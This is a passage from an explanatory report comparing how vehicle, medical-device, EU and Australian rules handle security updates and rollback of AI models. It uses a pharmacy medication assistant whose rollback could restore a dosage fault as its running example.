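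Makers must also deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Release 42 would be a poor way to deliver a security fix, because its new weights combine a correction with a change in how the model explains medicines. A separate classifier or adapter would let users receive the fix without the other changes. Under the Act's recitals, a security update that lowers risk and keeps the intended purpose is not a substantial modification. The AI Act is less clear about safety patches.

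The Act covers flaws that someone can exploit. A jailbreak that exposes customers' records would probably count, but accidentally confusing pounds with kilograms probably would not.

Two other provisions concern old versions. Users must be able to reset a product to its original state. If the reset reinstalls the first version, it also brings back every flaw fixed since, unless the product updates itself before use. Makers may keep public archives of old software but must clearly warn users about the risks of running unsupported versions.

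### Australia's criteria for public agencies

*Statement 36*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, covers rollback of AI systems more directly than any of these laws, but it is guidance, and its four criteria describe what government agencies "should" do.

Under criterion 120, an agency defines a rollout and rollback strategy that protects its data from corruption. Criterion 121 covers moving traffic between the old and new deployments without overwhelming the new one. Criterion 122 recommends health checks and start-up probes before any traffic reaches a service, and suggests continuing them during deployment. Criterion 123 recommends an automatic return to the "last stable version" after a critical failure the agency has defined in advance. For other failures, it recommends that people analyse the problem and decide what to do.

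The pharmacy's rollback rule already follows this division between software and staff. But the criteria don't define "stable". An agency that measured stability by uptime might restore a version like release 42, which runs without crashing.

### Evidence for the medication assistant

The chain would need different documents under each set of rules if those rules covered the assistant. The first row of the table counts the servers as vehicles.

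| Rules | Evidence for binding duties | Evidence that guidance or standards add |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | A certificate for the update process, the configuration before and after each update, and a demonstration that a server recovers from an interrupted one | Documents and presentations suggested in the interpretation document |
| FDA | Authorisation of the assistant, records that each update followed any authorised plan, and reports of corrections that reduce a health risk | The plan's three parts, in the recommended detail |
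| EU AI Act | Technical documentation with the planned changes, test results, logs and a monitoring plan, from August 2028 | Results under the European standards, once they are ready |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited flaws now, and from December 2027 a risk assessment, a list of software components and a secure way to send updates | Results under the European standards, once they are ready |
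| Australian Statement 36 | None under these four criteria | A rollback strategy, health-check results and a list of failures that trigger an automatic return |

### Recovery without a standard of behaviour

A recovery can satisfy several of these rules and still restore a dangerous model. Suppose the power fails while a server is installing release 41, the patch for the dosage fault. Under a rule like the one in Regulation 156, the server recovers correctly if it restores release 40. It would then resume recommending 440 milligrams for some children who should get 200.

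The gap matters less for a conventional car, because its previous software went through type approval and usually responds to the same inputs in the same way, though engineers may have discovered a flaw since then. NIST SP 800-193, which is guidance, has a similar limit because it concerns restoring firmware to an intact state. Australia's term "last stable version" lets the agency decide what behaviour is required.

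The AI Act and the FDA's rules offer more protection because their general safety requirements also apply to an earlier release once it returns to service. But neither specifies how often a fallback may give a dangerous answer, how recently someone must have tested it, or whether it must pass tests for faults discovered after its release. A reviewer has to look for those criteria in the operator's documents, which in the chain's case would be the qualification record for release 41.

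The chain can make these figures easier to enforce by putting the record in documents that a regulator reviews, such as its FDA protocol or its AI Act technical documentation. An inspector could then compare the chain's conduct with its stated limits.
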